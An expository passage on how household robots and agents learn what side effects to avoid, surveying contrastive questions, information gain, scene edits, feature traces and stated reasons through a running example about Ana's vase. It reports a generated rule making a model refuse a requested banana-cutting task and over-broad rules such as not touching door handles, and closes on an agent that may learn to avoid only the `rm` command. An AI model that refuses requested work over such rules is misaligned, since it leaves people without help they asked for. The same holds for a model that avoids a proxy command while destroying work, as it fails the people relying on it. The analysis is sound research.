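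Without any written rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Sermanet and colleagues then gave it lists of rules, which they call constitutions. The model itself wrote many of these rules, based on the dangerous scenes, and amended them whenever it generated a case they handled badly. The best overall list raised agreement to 87.7%, and Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws raised it to 85.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the model judged whether an instruction violated the rules when it had them, and whether the instruction was undesirable when it didn't. Still, most of the knowledge evidently came from the model. The rules made a much bigger difference when the researchers told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad. Agreement was then 33.6% without rules and 80.9% with the best overall list.

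Sermanet and colleagues found that the benchmark also allows a shortcut, since a model can often classify an instruction from its text alone. "Swing the chainsaw around", for example, is unsafe in any kitchen. They therefore collected by hand a smaller set of 59 scenes and 159 instructions, such as "Place finger under this", for which the answer depends on the image. In ASIMOV-2.0, the version by Jindal and colleagues, models still did worse with images than with text. Three leading models identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but for videos, the accuracy gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A model may therefore correctly answer that broken glass cuts people but fail to detect broken glass in a video.

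In a live demonstration, one of the generated constitutions stopped a model from approving a request to cut a banana because the model considered the banana fragile. Bananas do bruise easily, and fragility is often a good reason to leave an object alone, but the model was wrong to apply the rule to a change the person had asked for. A side-effect penalty should exclude requested changes by definition, but a rule based only on an object's properties can't distinguish them from side effects.

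Later tests cover more than judging a single instruction. *ARC* (2026) reports that Google introduced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its July 2026 release of Gemini Robotics 2. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for focusing on narrow aspects of safety, such as whether to accept or refuse an instruction, and also tests a robot's choice between recovering from a problem by itself and handing over to a person. Ana's robot would be safe if it either refused to tidy the shelf or reached around the vase, but only reaching around the vase would get the shelf tidied.

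### Common knowledge and one household

A language model can supply the prior that Ana's three answers lack. It has learned from text in which people often worry about broken glasses and hardly ever about red sponges, so it could replace the invented factor of a hundred between "fragile" and "red" with an estimate. It can also suggest prohibitions that no example has covered, such as keeping water away from the laptop, before any damage occurs.

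The drawback is that the prior is the same in every home. With two unnecessary constraints for every three correct ones, the robot would avoid many harmless things, and Ana would rarely notice. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a generated rule against touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a clinic but would seriously handicap the robot in most houses. They argue that people should edit the rules for each place. Ana can delete the rule about door handles once she has read it, but it is harder to notice that a rule is missing from a list of 128.

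Now suppose that Ana keeps a dried-out plastic pen that belonged to her grandmother. The robot correctly recognizes that the pen is cheap, sturdy and no longer writes, and a language model correctly predicts that most people would throw it out. If one such pen in 50 is a keepsake, the expected penalty for discarding it is 10 / 50 = 0.2, so the robot won't take even one extra step to save it. Setting the penalty for an irreplaceable object at 100 raises the expected penalty to 2, which would justify asking a question that takes one step. But the robot would then ask about 50 pens, on average, for each one it saves.

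After Ana objects, general knowledge becomes useful again. A robot with only the four attributes might infer that she minds losing any plastic object unused for a year. With a language model, it could infer that people seldom care about dried-out pens in general, so her reason probably concerns this pen. The robot can then store an exception for it, as Tan and colleagues' robot does for a favorite pencil, and keep throwing out the others.

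## Questions that change one property at a time

A language model may suggest that Ana cares more about fragility than about color, but only Ana can confirm it. She will only answer so many questions, so the robot has to choose them well. Asking about the cup after the vase taught it nothing about which attribute matters. It could instead ask a contrastive question, which compares two cases that differ in one respect, such as whether Ana would still mind if the vase were plastic but otherwise unchanged. If she wouldn't, the vase's fragility is part of the reason she objects.

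Suppose Ana's rule is one of the 15 "and" rules, which penalize moving an object if it has every attribute on a list. The robot asks whether she would still mind in four cases:

1. The vase is plastic.
2. It belongs to nobody.
3. It is clear instead of red.
4. It stands on the floor instead of the left shelf.

Each case removes one attribute and keeps the other three. Ana no longer minds exactly when the removed attribute is on her list. If she no longer minds in the first two cases but still minds in the last two, her rule is "fragile and owned". Four answers identify any of the other 14 rules in the same way.

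Three yes/no questions can't guarantee this, even if the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. Three answers can come out in only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so at least two of the 15 rules would produce the same answers. The robot does sometimes need only three questions. The list can't be empty, so if Ana still minds after the first three changes, her list must consist of the fourth attribute alone, which is true of only one of the 15 rules.

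Twenty attributes would allow over a million "and" rules, but 20 questions would still be enough. Changing one attribute at a time isn't always fastest, though. If the robot knows that exactly one of the 20 matters, it can ask about a vase with ten of them removed, then halve the remaining candidates with each further question. This takes at most five questions, compared with up to 19 if it removes one attribute at a time.

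### When every answer is the same

The four questions fail if Ana minds the robot moving anything that is fragile or owned, because she would still object to it moving her plastic vase or a glass vase that belongs to nobody.

| Change to the vase | Rule: fragile | Rule: fragile and owned | Rule: fragile or owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic | doesn't mind | doesn't mind | still minds |
| Belongs to nobody | still minds | doesn't mind | still minds |
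| Clear | still minds | still minds | still minds |
| On the floor | still minds | still minds | still minds |

A robot that considers only "and" rules could draw a false conclusion from these answers. After hearing "still minds" three times, it would infer that the remaining attribute must be the reason and stop asking. That attribute is the left shelf in the order above, but it depends on the order of the questions. If the robot asks the fourth question anyway, no "and" rule fits the answers, so it can tell that its hypothesis space is too small.

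To find an "or" rule, the robot has to start from the harmless blue box and add attributes. It asks four questions: whether Ana would mind if the box were made of glass, belonged to her, were red, or stood on the left shelf. She would mind only the first two changes, so the rule is "fragile or owned". These questions can identify any of the 15 "or" rules, but they fail for "and" rules with more than one attribute. If Ana minds only when an object is both fragile and owned, she will say the altered box is fine all four times. Adding an attribute to a harmless object tests whether it is sufficient by itself. To test whether an attribute is necessary, the robot can remove it from a forbidden object.

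Asking all eight questions still leaves 64 of the 16,384 unrestricted rules, because the questions cover every combination with one or three attributes but none of the six with exactly two. For instance, Ana might mind the robot moving fragile things only if they are hers or on the left shelf. To find out whether she does, the robot would have to ask about some of those six combinations.

### The expected value of an answer

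The usual way to choose among possible questions is by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty on average. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it in a form that is easy to interpret:

expected information gain = H(answer) − average over rules of H(answer | rule)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an answer that is "yes" with probability p,

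H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 50% and 0 if the answer is certain. The first term of the gain is the robot's uncertainty about what Ana will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her rule, because people sometimes hesitate or make mistakes. If Ana always answers according to her rule, the second term is zero.

Suppose the 15 "and" rules are equally likely and the robot asks about a plastic version of the vase. Seven of the rules don't mention fragility, so they predict that Ana still minds. The gain is therefore H(7/15) = 0.997 bits. The table compares this with other questions.

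| Question about | Rules that predict an objection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Another object with all four attributes | 15 of 15 | 0 bits |
| The vase with one attribute removed | 7 of 15 | 0.997 bits |
| The vase with two attributes removed | 3 of 15 | 0.722 bits |
| An object with one attribute, such as the wine glass | 1 of 15 | 0.353 bits |

Identifying one of 15 equally likely rules takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out, so three questions can't be enough.

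The best question depends on the prior. Suppose the robot considers only the four single-attribute rules and gives color and place a hundredth of the weight of the other two. Asking about the wine glass then gives almost exactly 1 bit of information, because "fragile" and "owned" are equally likely and predict different answers. Asking about the sponge gives only 0.045 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract the burden of each question, such as the person's time, from its gain, and prove that the robot should stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its burden. If that burden is equivalent to 0.1 bits, the robot asks about the glass but not the sponge. One of their measures of burden favors a softer version of changing one property at a time. It is lower for comparisons in which one feature differs much more than any other, because people may find them easier to interpret.

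An earlier criterion, volume removal, left out the person's uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options, because the robot can't predict which one the person will pick. In user studies with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot, participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier. But information gain doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be, so one bit about an object the robot meets every day counts as much as one bit about an object it rarely meets.

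### Properties that never come apart

Information gain can only rank the available questions. If every object in the kitchen resembled either the vase or the box, all 15 "and" rules would predict the same answer to every question about a real object, so those questions would all have a gain of zero.

In Anand and Saisubramanian's method, the robot asks more about clusters where its model was wrong. If a penalty on red things has predicted all of Ana's answers correctly, the robot has no errors to guide its choice of cluster. It picks states at random within a cluster, so it may happen to pick the wine glass, but nothing directs it to an object that is red or fragile but not both.

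One remedy is to ask people about imagined scenes. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that carries coffee across a cluttered table. It samples several possible sets of preferences from its current probability distribution over them, plans the best path for each, and finds the pair of paths whose comparison would be most informative. It repeats the search with the objects in different positions, then asks the person to choose between the two paths in the most informative pair overall. If the phone always lay beside the fruit, the method could move them apart and show one path over each.

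In simulation, a comparison method restricted to the existing layout stopped producing useful questions after about eight rounds. Tung and colleagues also tested 25 people, who answered six questions for each method and task. Participants were told to keep the coffee away from electronics, so the true reward was known. The median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 for their method, compared with 0.75 for random paths in random layouts and 0.51 for the method that kept the existing layout. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, so much of the benefit may come simply from varying the scene.

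Rearranging objects shows whether the learned penalty tracks one object or its neighbors, but not which of that object's properties it tracks. Moving the vase to another shelf before a demonstration has the same limitation.

### Editing the scene while the robot repeats its motion

The robot proposes the changes in *CRED*, but the person does in Ngui and colleagues' method, FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces). FERRET addresses the ambiguity of physical corrections. If Ana pulls the robot's arm away from a laptop, she also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for her correction.

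FERRET therefore lets the person correct the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. The arm's path, speed and posture stay the same, so they can't explain why the motion became acceptable. Scene edits can also express preferences that have nothing to do with the arm, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. The system uses extended reality, so a virtual robot can pass over a virtual laptop without damaging anything, and the person can swap an empty cup for a full one.

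Each edit produces a series of states that runs from bad to acceptable, and a network learns a cost that falls along the series. FERRET also accepts ordinary corrections of the arm in the same form. Ngui and colleagues compared their relational model, which scores each object separately, with their two graph networks. Graph passes messages twice and SoftGraph once. SoftGraph also limits the influence of large or distant objects by dividing each relative position by a constant plus the distance, which keeps the size of the result below 1. With a constant of 10 cm, an object 10 cm away gives 0.5 and one a meter away gives 0.91.

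The experiments also included FERL, an earlier method that learns from corrections of the arm and doesn't use object attributes. In the simplest test, the robot should not pass over a laptop. All the networks learned this from arm corrections, although the Graph model needed more of them. Only the relational model learned roughly the same cost from scene edits as from arm corrections. The two graph models penalized too wide an area, and FERL learned only small regions of high cost over the laptop.

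The most relevant test put a harmless cup next to the laptop. Corrections that moved the arm away from one object also moved it away from the other, and no network learned from them that the laptop was the reason for the corrections. All of the networks assigned a high penalty to the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood. When the corrections moved the laptop away and left the cup in place, the relational model learned a penalty close to the true one. The graph models again penalized too wide an area, and FERL failed to connect the penalty with the laptop.

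In the third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues supplied arm corrections with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" examples with a closed one. Training encouraged the cost to stay constant for the closed-cup examples. FERL learned the same cost for both cups because it had no information about whether a cup was open. The two graph models had almost no error with the closed cup, and Ngui and colleagues suggest that such models may be better at learning costs that depend on attributes. The test supports contrasting an open cup with a closed one, but it isn't evidence that people should correct the scene instead of the robot, because it used no scene edits.

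Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves, entered the objects' types and attributes by hand, and ran no user study. The tests therefore show that well-chosen scene edits contain the necessary information, but not that someone like Ana would make such edits. She might move the laptop and the cup together, which would leave them as hard to tell apart as before.

Even a careful edit can change more than one property. When Ana moves the laptop, she also changes its distance from the cup and from the edge of the table. The relational model does not use those distances, which may be one reason it did well when only the laptop mattered. If the real problem were that an open cup stood next to the laptop, the relational model could not learn this from the same edit.

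### Minimal edits in text

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried the same idea earlier with language in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to rewrite negative movie reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, without unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes. The editors rarely had reason to change words such as "horror" or "romantic", so these words appeared equally often in positive and negative versions.

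A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews was 80% accurate on other originals but only 51% accurate on rewritten ones, about the same as guessing. It had learned, among other things, that "horror" indicated a bad review. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on the originals and rewrites together, it was 84% accurate on originals and 87% accurate on rewrites.

Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports on a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and the edited examples sometimes made models less robust to difficult cases.

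Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. If editors change only one of several features that matter, the label changes while the others stay the same, so a learner treats those others as irrelevant. On the same sentence task, a model trained on edits that inserted words was 79% accurate on new edits of that kind. It was 55% accurate on edits that added or removed a negation, where a model trained on the same amount of unedited data was 69% accurate.

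The same could happen in Ana's kitchen. Suppose she minds the robot moving things only if they are both fragile and hers, and she always makes the vase harmless to move by swapping it for a plastic one. Ownership, like color, then stays the same while her answer changes. The linear model that learns by gradient descent would put all its weight on fragility, so the robot would avoid wine glasses that belong to nobody.

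If Ana's rule is "fragile or owned", the smallest edit that makes breaking the vase harmless has to change both attributes. The resulting pair, a glass vase she owns and a plastic vase nobody owns, fits "fragile", "owned", "fragile and owned" and "fragile or owned" equally well. Asking for as few changes as possible therefore doesn't guarantee a contrastive pair.

### Starting from the robot's mistake

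Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, use the robot's own behavior to decide what to ask. In their example, a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes when a user asks for a glass one. The system then works as follows:

1. The user demonstrates how to fetch the glass mug.
2. The system looks for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as the user did. Here, that change is a ceramic mug in place of the glass one.
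3. It shows the user the robot succeeding in the altered scene, and asks whether the mug's material should matter.
4. If the user says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with other materials and trains the robot on them.

Peng and colleagues call the altered run a counterfactual demonstration. They had 20 people each judge 12 failures in simulated tasks. Participants were significantly better at identifying what had confused the robot when they saw the counterfactual demonstration as well as the failure. In an earlier pilot without such demonstrations, none of the five participants did better than chance.

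A robot could use the same search on a penalty, much as the counterfactual method in Delzer and Bender's comparison uses it on images. In the linear model of color and fragility, making the vase clear lowers the predicted penalty from 10 to 1, while making the vase plastic lowers the penalty only to 9. The robot should therefore ask about a clear glass vase. Ana's objection would correct the shortcut, as the glass jug did.

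This approach tests only the properties the robot's penalty already depends on. If the penalty doesn't depend on ownership, changing the owner doesn't change the prediction, so the search will never select that question. The robot also has to ask about properties that have no weight in its penalty, or it will miss reasons it hasn't learned.

### Impossible and untidy edits

Some contrastive questions require impossible changes. Ana's vase can't stop being fragile and still be the same glass vase. A plastic copy would also be lighter and cheaper, and perhaps not the one her sister gave her. If Ana says she wouldn't mind the robot moving the copy, her reason could be any of these differences. The robot would conclude that fragility matters, because price and sentimental value aren't among its four attributes.

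It could also ask about a cheap glass vase. If Ana minds the robot moving that too, price is probably not the reason. But somebody has to think of price first, and each extra property requires another comparison. If the questions use real objects, Ana doesn't have to imagine anything, but a household of 40 objects may not contain a suitable one. Her glass jug differs from the vase in both color and place, so even that useful example wasn't strictly contrastive.

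An image editor can generate a picture of an object that doesn't exist, if it changes only what it should. Peng and colleagues assume an editor that can alter any property on a known list, and search by trying every option. They acknowledge that this may be impractical in cluttered real scenes. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that edited data can fail to remove a shortcut if the editor infers the most likely context of its input. For example, an editor asked for a plastic vase might infer a picnic setting and put the vase outdoors.

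Automatic editing of text has a similar problem. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to make answers better or worse in one respect, such as clarity, and acknowledge that other features, such as length, may change too. They therefore pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie, since neither answer addresses the question. This discourages the reward model from favoring an answer for its length alone. Training with these edits and ties raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%. But a flexible model could learn to ignore length when the answers are irrelevant and still favor it when they are relevant, so ties reduce the problem without ruling it out.

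For Ana's robot, a tie could be a pair of pictures in which the robot goes near neither version of the vase. Ana has no preference between the pictures, so the robot shouldn't either, however much the editor changed the vase's size.

### When Ana answers wrongly

Four questions are enough only if Ana answers all of them correctly. In Peng and colleagues' study, some tasks required a particular property, such as reaching a blue object and not a red one. Participants recognized that the altered scene didn't match the goal 79% of the time. The researchers had assigned these goals, so people might do better with their own preferences. But if Ana answered correctly 79% of the time, her chance of getting all four right would be 0.79⁴, or 39%.

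The robot would then learn much less from asking about the plastic vase. Its uncertainty about the answer is still almost 1 bit, but H(0.21) = 0.74 bits of that comes from Ana's mistakes, so the expected gain falls from 0.997 to 0.26 bits. At that rate, the robot would need at least 15 questions to gain the 3.9 bits needed to identify an "and" rule. If it asks each of the four questions three times and goes with the majority, the chance of getting all four right rises to only 62%. Even that assumes Ana's mistakes are independent, but if she misunderstands "owned", she may give the same wrong answer each time.

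A single mistaken answer can also make Ana appear to follow an "or" rule. If she objects only to moving fragile things but wrongly says she would mind the plastic vase, all four of her answers are "still minds". Before ruling out "and" rules, the robot can ask about the glass version of the box. If she minds, it can ask about the plastic vase again. She should give the same answer if she follows an "or" rule, but will probably correct herself if she objects only to moving fragile things.

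The answers the robot allows matter too. Suppose it asks Ana whether she would rather it moved the red glass vase or an otherwise identical clear one. If color doesn't matter to her, she still has to choose one, and the robot may take her choice as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers in their simulations. This option is especially useful in a contrastive comparison, because "about equal" is the correct answer when the property doesn't matter to Ana.

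## Feedback that names or traces the feature

With contrastive questions, the robot has to infer Ana's reason for objecting from the pattern of her answers. It could also ask her for the reason. This would help even when attributes always occur together, as fragility and redness have in her answers so far, because she can say that the vase would break.

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added such a question to ordinary comparisons. A person watches two trajectories of a simulated car, says which is better, and then picks the feature most responsible for the difference. The seven possible features include speed and distance to other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner keeps a probability b(θ) for each possible set of weights θ. After an answer a to a question q, it updates this to

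b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a | θ, q)

For the feature question, the probability that the person names feature f is

P(f | θ, q) = exp(β · θ_f · d_f) / Σ exp(β · θ_i · d_i)

where d_f is how much the two trajectories differ in feature f, the sum runs over all features, and β is higher for people who make fewer mistakes. People are therefore most likely to name a feature that matters to them and also differs a lot between the trajectories.

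Suppose the robot asks Ana whether she would rather it moved the vase or the blue box, which differ in all four attributes. If the four single-attribute rules start out equally likely, they remain so after she chooses the box, because they all predict that choice. She then says that fragility made the difference. If each rule gives its own attribute a penalty weight of 1 and the others 0, and β is 2.5, which Basu and colleagues used in some of their simulations, Ana would name the right attribute 80% of the time and each wrong one 6.6% of the time. Her answer therefore raises the probability of "fragile" from 25% to 80%. The same answer about a similar pair would raise it to 98%, if any mistakes were independent.

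Basu and colleagues tested the feature question on ten students, who each answered 20 comparisons with it and 20 without. In new traffic scenes, the students preferred the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. But each comparison with a feature question required two answers, so some of the gain may come from asking more questions.

The comparisons also became more reliable. In a pilot study, the estimated β for comparisons was 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them. If one trajectory's reward is higher by 0.5, these values mean that a person would choose it 69% of the time without feature questions and 94% of the time with them. One possible reason is that the learner chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

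Allowing "I don't know" as an answer to the feature question helped too. In a simulation with one true reward, the total probability on rewards close to the true one rose from 0.6 to 0.8. When the learner also tried to predict which questions people would skip, that probability fell to 0.23, about as low as with no feature questions.

The method needs a list of features that people understand and that includes the one that matters, which for Ana might be sentimental value.

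### Showing a feature by moving the robot

People may be able to demonstrate a feature that isn't on the list. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduced feature traces, in which a person moves the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "too close to the laptop", the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. This is the FERL method that Ngui and colleagues later compared with their own method for learning from scene edits. It works as follows:

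1. The robot notices that no weighting of its existing features explains a person's correction.
2. It asks for traces of the missing feature.
3. A network learns to give every state a value between 0 and 1 that falls along each trace.
4. The robot adds this feature to its list and uses the original correction to set the feature's weight.

A trace of 39 states, the average length in one set of experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs. Another 90 pairs train the network to assign similar values to the ten starting states and similar values to the ten final states.

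In three tasks on a real robot arm, rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from demonstrations, however much data the two methods received. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were far better than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than those taught by experts. But the researchers had told them what to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the feature behind their own corrections. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching a reward from scratch. The person teaches each feature separately, then teaches how to combine them.

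Traces can also contain misleading correlations. When the hand moves away from the laptop, the elbow moves too and the wrist may turn. Bobu and colleagues found that a network given all 97 numbers describing the arm and the objects frequently relied on such coincidences. They cut the list to 36 numbers, but for some features still had to train on positions alone or orientations alone. An automatic procedure chose correctly between these two about 85% of the time. The person also has to give traces with the laptop in several places, because if it never moves, being far from it is the same as being far from one spot on the table.

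Traces work best for quantities the robot can change gradually, such as distance or tilt. Ana can't trace fragility, for example, because she can't move her vase from fragile to sturdy. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to have difficulty teaching abstract features, such as comfort, and features that change abruptly.

### When context changes how much a feature matters

A robot may know that distance from the stove matters, but this distance matters much less when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, teach a robot this kind of dependence one feature at a time. A network computes a "calibrated" feature from the original feature and the full state. When the stove is off, the calibrated feature should have the same value at every distance.

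To train the network, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects the distance from the stove. The person can choose either state or answer that they are equal. If p is the model's probability that the person picks the first state, the loss for an "equal" answer is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is one half, so training pushes the two values together.

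"Equal" answers are particularly useful for side-effect penalties because they can reveal false alarms, which Ana would rarely notice from the robot's behavior. If she says that standing 10 cm and 50 cm from a cold stove are equally good, the robot learns that it doesn't need to keep away.

In simulation, the researchers first used 100 questions to teach the robot how heat affects the importance of distance from the stove. After five further comparisons between whole states, the learned reward ranked new pairs correctly 80.2% of the time. The best baseline, whose first 100 questions were about overall preferences, reached 65.3%. Across twelve such tests, the advantage after five comparisons ranged from 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points. In each environment, the advantage was smallest when context affected all three features. In the other tests, the method had prior information about which feature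 depended on context, and the baselines did not.

Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about two features, answering 100 questions about each, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues expected to take 8–10 minutes per feature. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average rating of how well the robot had captured a preference rose from 12.3 for the original feature to 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Most participants wanted the robot to stay further from a hotter stove, but one also wanted it to avoid the space directly above the stove when the stove was off, which a language model probably would not have inferred from general knowledge.

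The simulated robot sometimes failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame random sampling, which can miss important cases. A robot that picks the heat at random from a continuous range will almost never ask about a stove that is completely off, so it has to include that case deliberately.

### Turning spoken reasons into relevant features

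People can also give their reasons in words. A reason such as "avoids collisions" can apply to many tasks, and Hwang and colleagues use this to transfer what a robot learns from stated reasons to new tasks. The robot still has to connect the words to its own features.

In Peng, Sun and colleagues' *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), a person compares two options and says which features mattered. GPT-4 converted written descriptions of flight preferences into lists of relevant features. The method treats every feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two options while keeping the person's choice.

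Suppose Ana would rather the robot move a blue plastic box than a red glass vase "because the vase would break". The robot can swap the two objects' color, ownership and shelf, separately or together, to create seven new comparisons in which it assumes she still prefers that it move the box. In one of them, the box is red and the vase is blue. The vase is red in half of the eight comparisons and the box is red in the other half, so color no longer helps predict her choice.

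Peng and colleagues use this cautious version, which swaps only the values in the original pair. A more general version gives the unmentioned features any possible values, which assumes they never matter.

Peng and colleagues also asked people to compare the options one feature at a time. Together, the two additions produced more accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, especially when few features mattered. In a study with 36 people, those who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences, were more frustrated and took longer than those who compared only whole options. A third group, which also described what mattered, showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. With only 12 people per group, this is weak evidence that the descriptions required no extra effort.

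Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine words with demonstrations. Their robot describes a scene with 19 numbers, such as the positions of its hand and a laptop. GPT-4o reads an instruction and marks which of these numbers are relevant, producing what the researchers call a mask. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalizes any resulting change in the reward:

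total loss = loss on demonstrations + λ · Σ | r(state with noise) − r(state) |

Here λ determines how much the second term counts.

In the linear model, weights of 3 for color and 1 for fragility fit Ana's answers about the vase, the cup and the box. If she says she is worried about breakage, the mask marks color as irrelevant. Those weights then incur a loss, because noise of size ε in the color signal changes the prediction by 3ε. Only weights of 0 for color and 10 for fragility fit her answers without this loss. Her reason therefore rules out the weights of 3 and 1, as her objection about the glass jug does.

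A simpler method deletes the irrelevant inputs, but this worked poorly with masks from the language model, which are sometimes wrong. If the mask wrongly marks fragility as irrelevant, a robot that deletes fragility can't distinguish the clear jug from the blue box in this model. With the noise method and a small λ, Ana's objection about the jug can still bring the weight on fragility close to 10. But without an example like the jug, both methods would put all the weight on color.

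In simulation, a baseline that gave the reward network the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do comparably well. The table shows how accurate the language model's masks were. Precision is the share of the numbers the model marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
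|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified using the demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |

To clarify "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person guided the arm around the laptop, the model can infer "Stay away from the laptop". It found the right meaning 76.4% of the time in a test with six simple preferences. Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks but also a few relevant ones. Keeping an irrelevant number could allow a shortcut, and removing a relevant one could push the robot toward one.

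### What each form requires

| Feedback | What the person does | What the method needs | Amount used in a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature question | Names the feature that made the difference | A list of understandable features that includes the right one | 20 comparisons, with two answers each |
| Feature trace | Moves the robot from where the feature is strong to where it is weak | A feature that the person can demonstrate | 10 traces per feature |
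| Context question | Says which state better respects a feature, or that they are equal | A known feature whose importance varies | 100 questions per feature, with little gain after 50 |
| Reason in words | Says what mattered | A correct reading of the words | A description with each comparison |

These studies taught different things, so the last column doesn't show which form is most efficient. For Ana's vase, a feature question is the obvious choice because fragility is already on the robot's list. A trace would be better for teaching the robot how much room to leave around the vase, since few people could give the distance in centimeters.

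### "Don't touch that, it's Casey's"

Suppose Ana's friend Casey has left a blue plastic lunch box on the table. The robot reaches for it, and Ana says, "Don't touch that, it's Casey's." She has told the robot that it mustn't touch this object, that the object belongs to Casey, and that this is the reason.

Without the fact about Casey, the robot might describe the lunch box the same way as the blue box that Ana allowed it to move, and no rule would fit both answers. Once it records that the lunch box is owned, "owned" is the only one of the 15 "and" rules that fits all of Ana's answers. Eight of the 15 "or" rules also fit, including "fragile or owned".

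None of the four forms of feedback captures her whole sentence. A feature question would record that ownership mattered, but not who owned the lunch box. A trace wouldn't help, because no arm movement gradually changes who owns something. A mask would mark the owner as relevant without identifying the owner as Casey. The robot needs somewhere to store a permission, an owner and a rule, which Tan and colleagues' ownership robot has.

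Ana's sentence doesn't settle how far the rule extends. She may mean only Casey's things, or anything that belongs to a guest. Her earlier objections about her own vase and cup suggest that the rule covers everyone's things, but those objects were also fragile.

Ana's silence about fragility also doesn't show that fragility is irrelevant, because the lunch box isn't fragile. If the robot compares the lunch box with the blue box nobody owns, the general version of Peng and colleagues' method would imply that Ana would rather it moved a wine glass nobody owns than Casey's lunch box. The cautious version would create no new comparisons, because the two boxes differ only in ownership and swapping their other attributes changes nothing.

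### Checking a stated reason

People may leave out a feature because it hasn't caused a problem yet. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of Alice, who is setting up a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first tells the program to minimize the price, and when it picks a flight with a stopover, she adds a penalty for stopovers. The program then picks the right flight, so she makes no more changes. Later, it buys an overnight flight because she forgot to mention overnight flights.

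Their remedy is to ask Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that she cares whether a flight is overnight. In another version, she sets the weights of a few features and the program fixes the rest. Similarly, Ana's robot should still ask about the wine glass after she has explained about Casey.

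A stated reason can also be wrong. In several of these studies, the researchers assigned participants their preferences, so participants could read the right reason from their instructions. The students in Basu and colleagues' study used their own preferences, and the reasons they gave seemed to help, but the researchers had no independent way to check them.

Ana might say that the vase is fragile because that is easier than admitting she doesn't want anyone handling her things. Suppose the robot considers "fragile" and "owned" equally likely, and expects her to name the true reason 80% of the time and the other one 20%. When she says "it's fragile", the probability of "fragile" rises to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The robot then asks about a plastic vase that is also hers, and she still minds. If her answers to these questions are right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about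 0.44 to 1, and the probability of "fragile" drops to 31%. A robot that treated her stated reason as certain would keep "fragile" at 100%.

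## Avoiding destructive actions in software agents

Language-model agents that edit files and run commands raise the same question as Ana's robot. Suppose Ana uses one to tidy a folder on her laptop. In training, its developers penalized it whenever it destroyed somebody's work with `rm`, the usual command for deleting files on Mac and Linux, and never penalized it for listing or reading files. The agent may have learned to avoid losing work that someone wants to keep, or only to avoid `rm`. Both rules fit its training, but they differ on two of these three commands.

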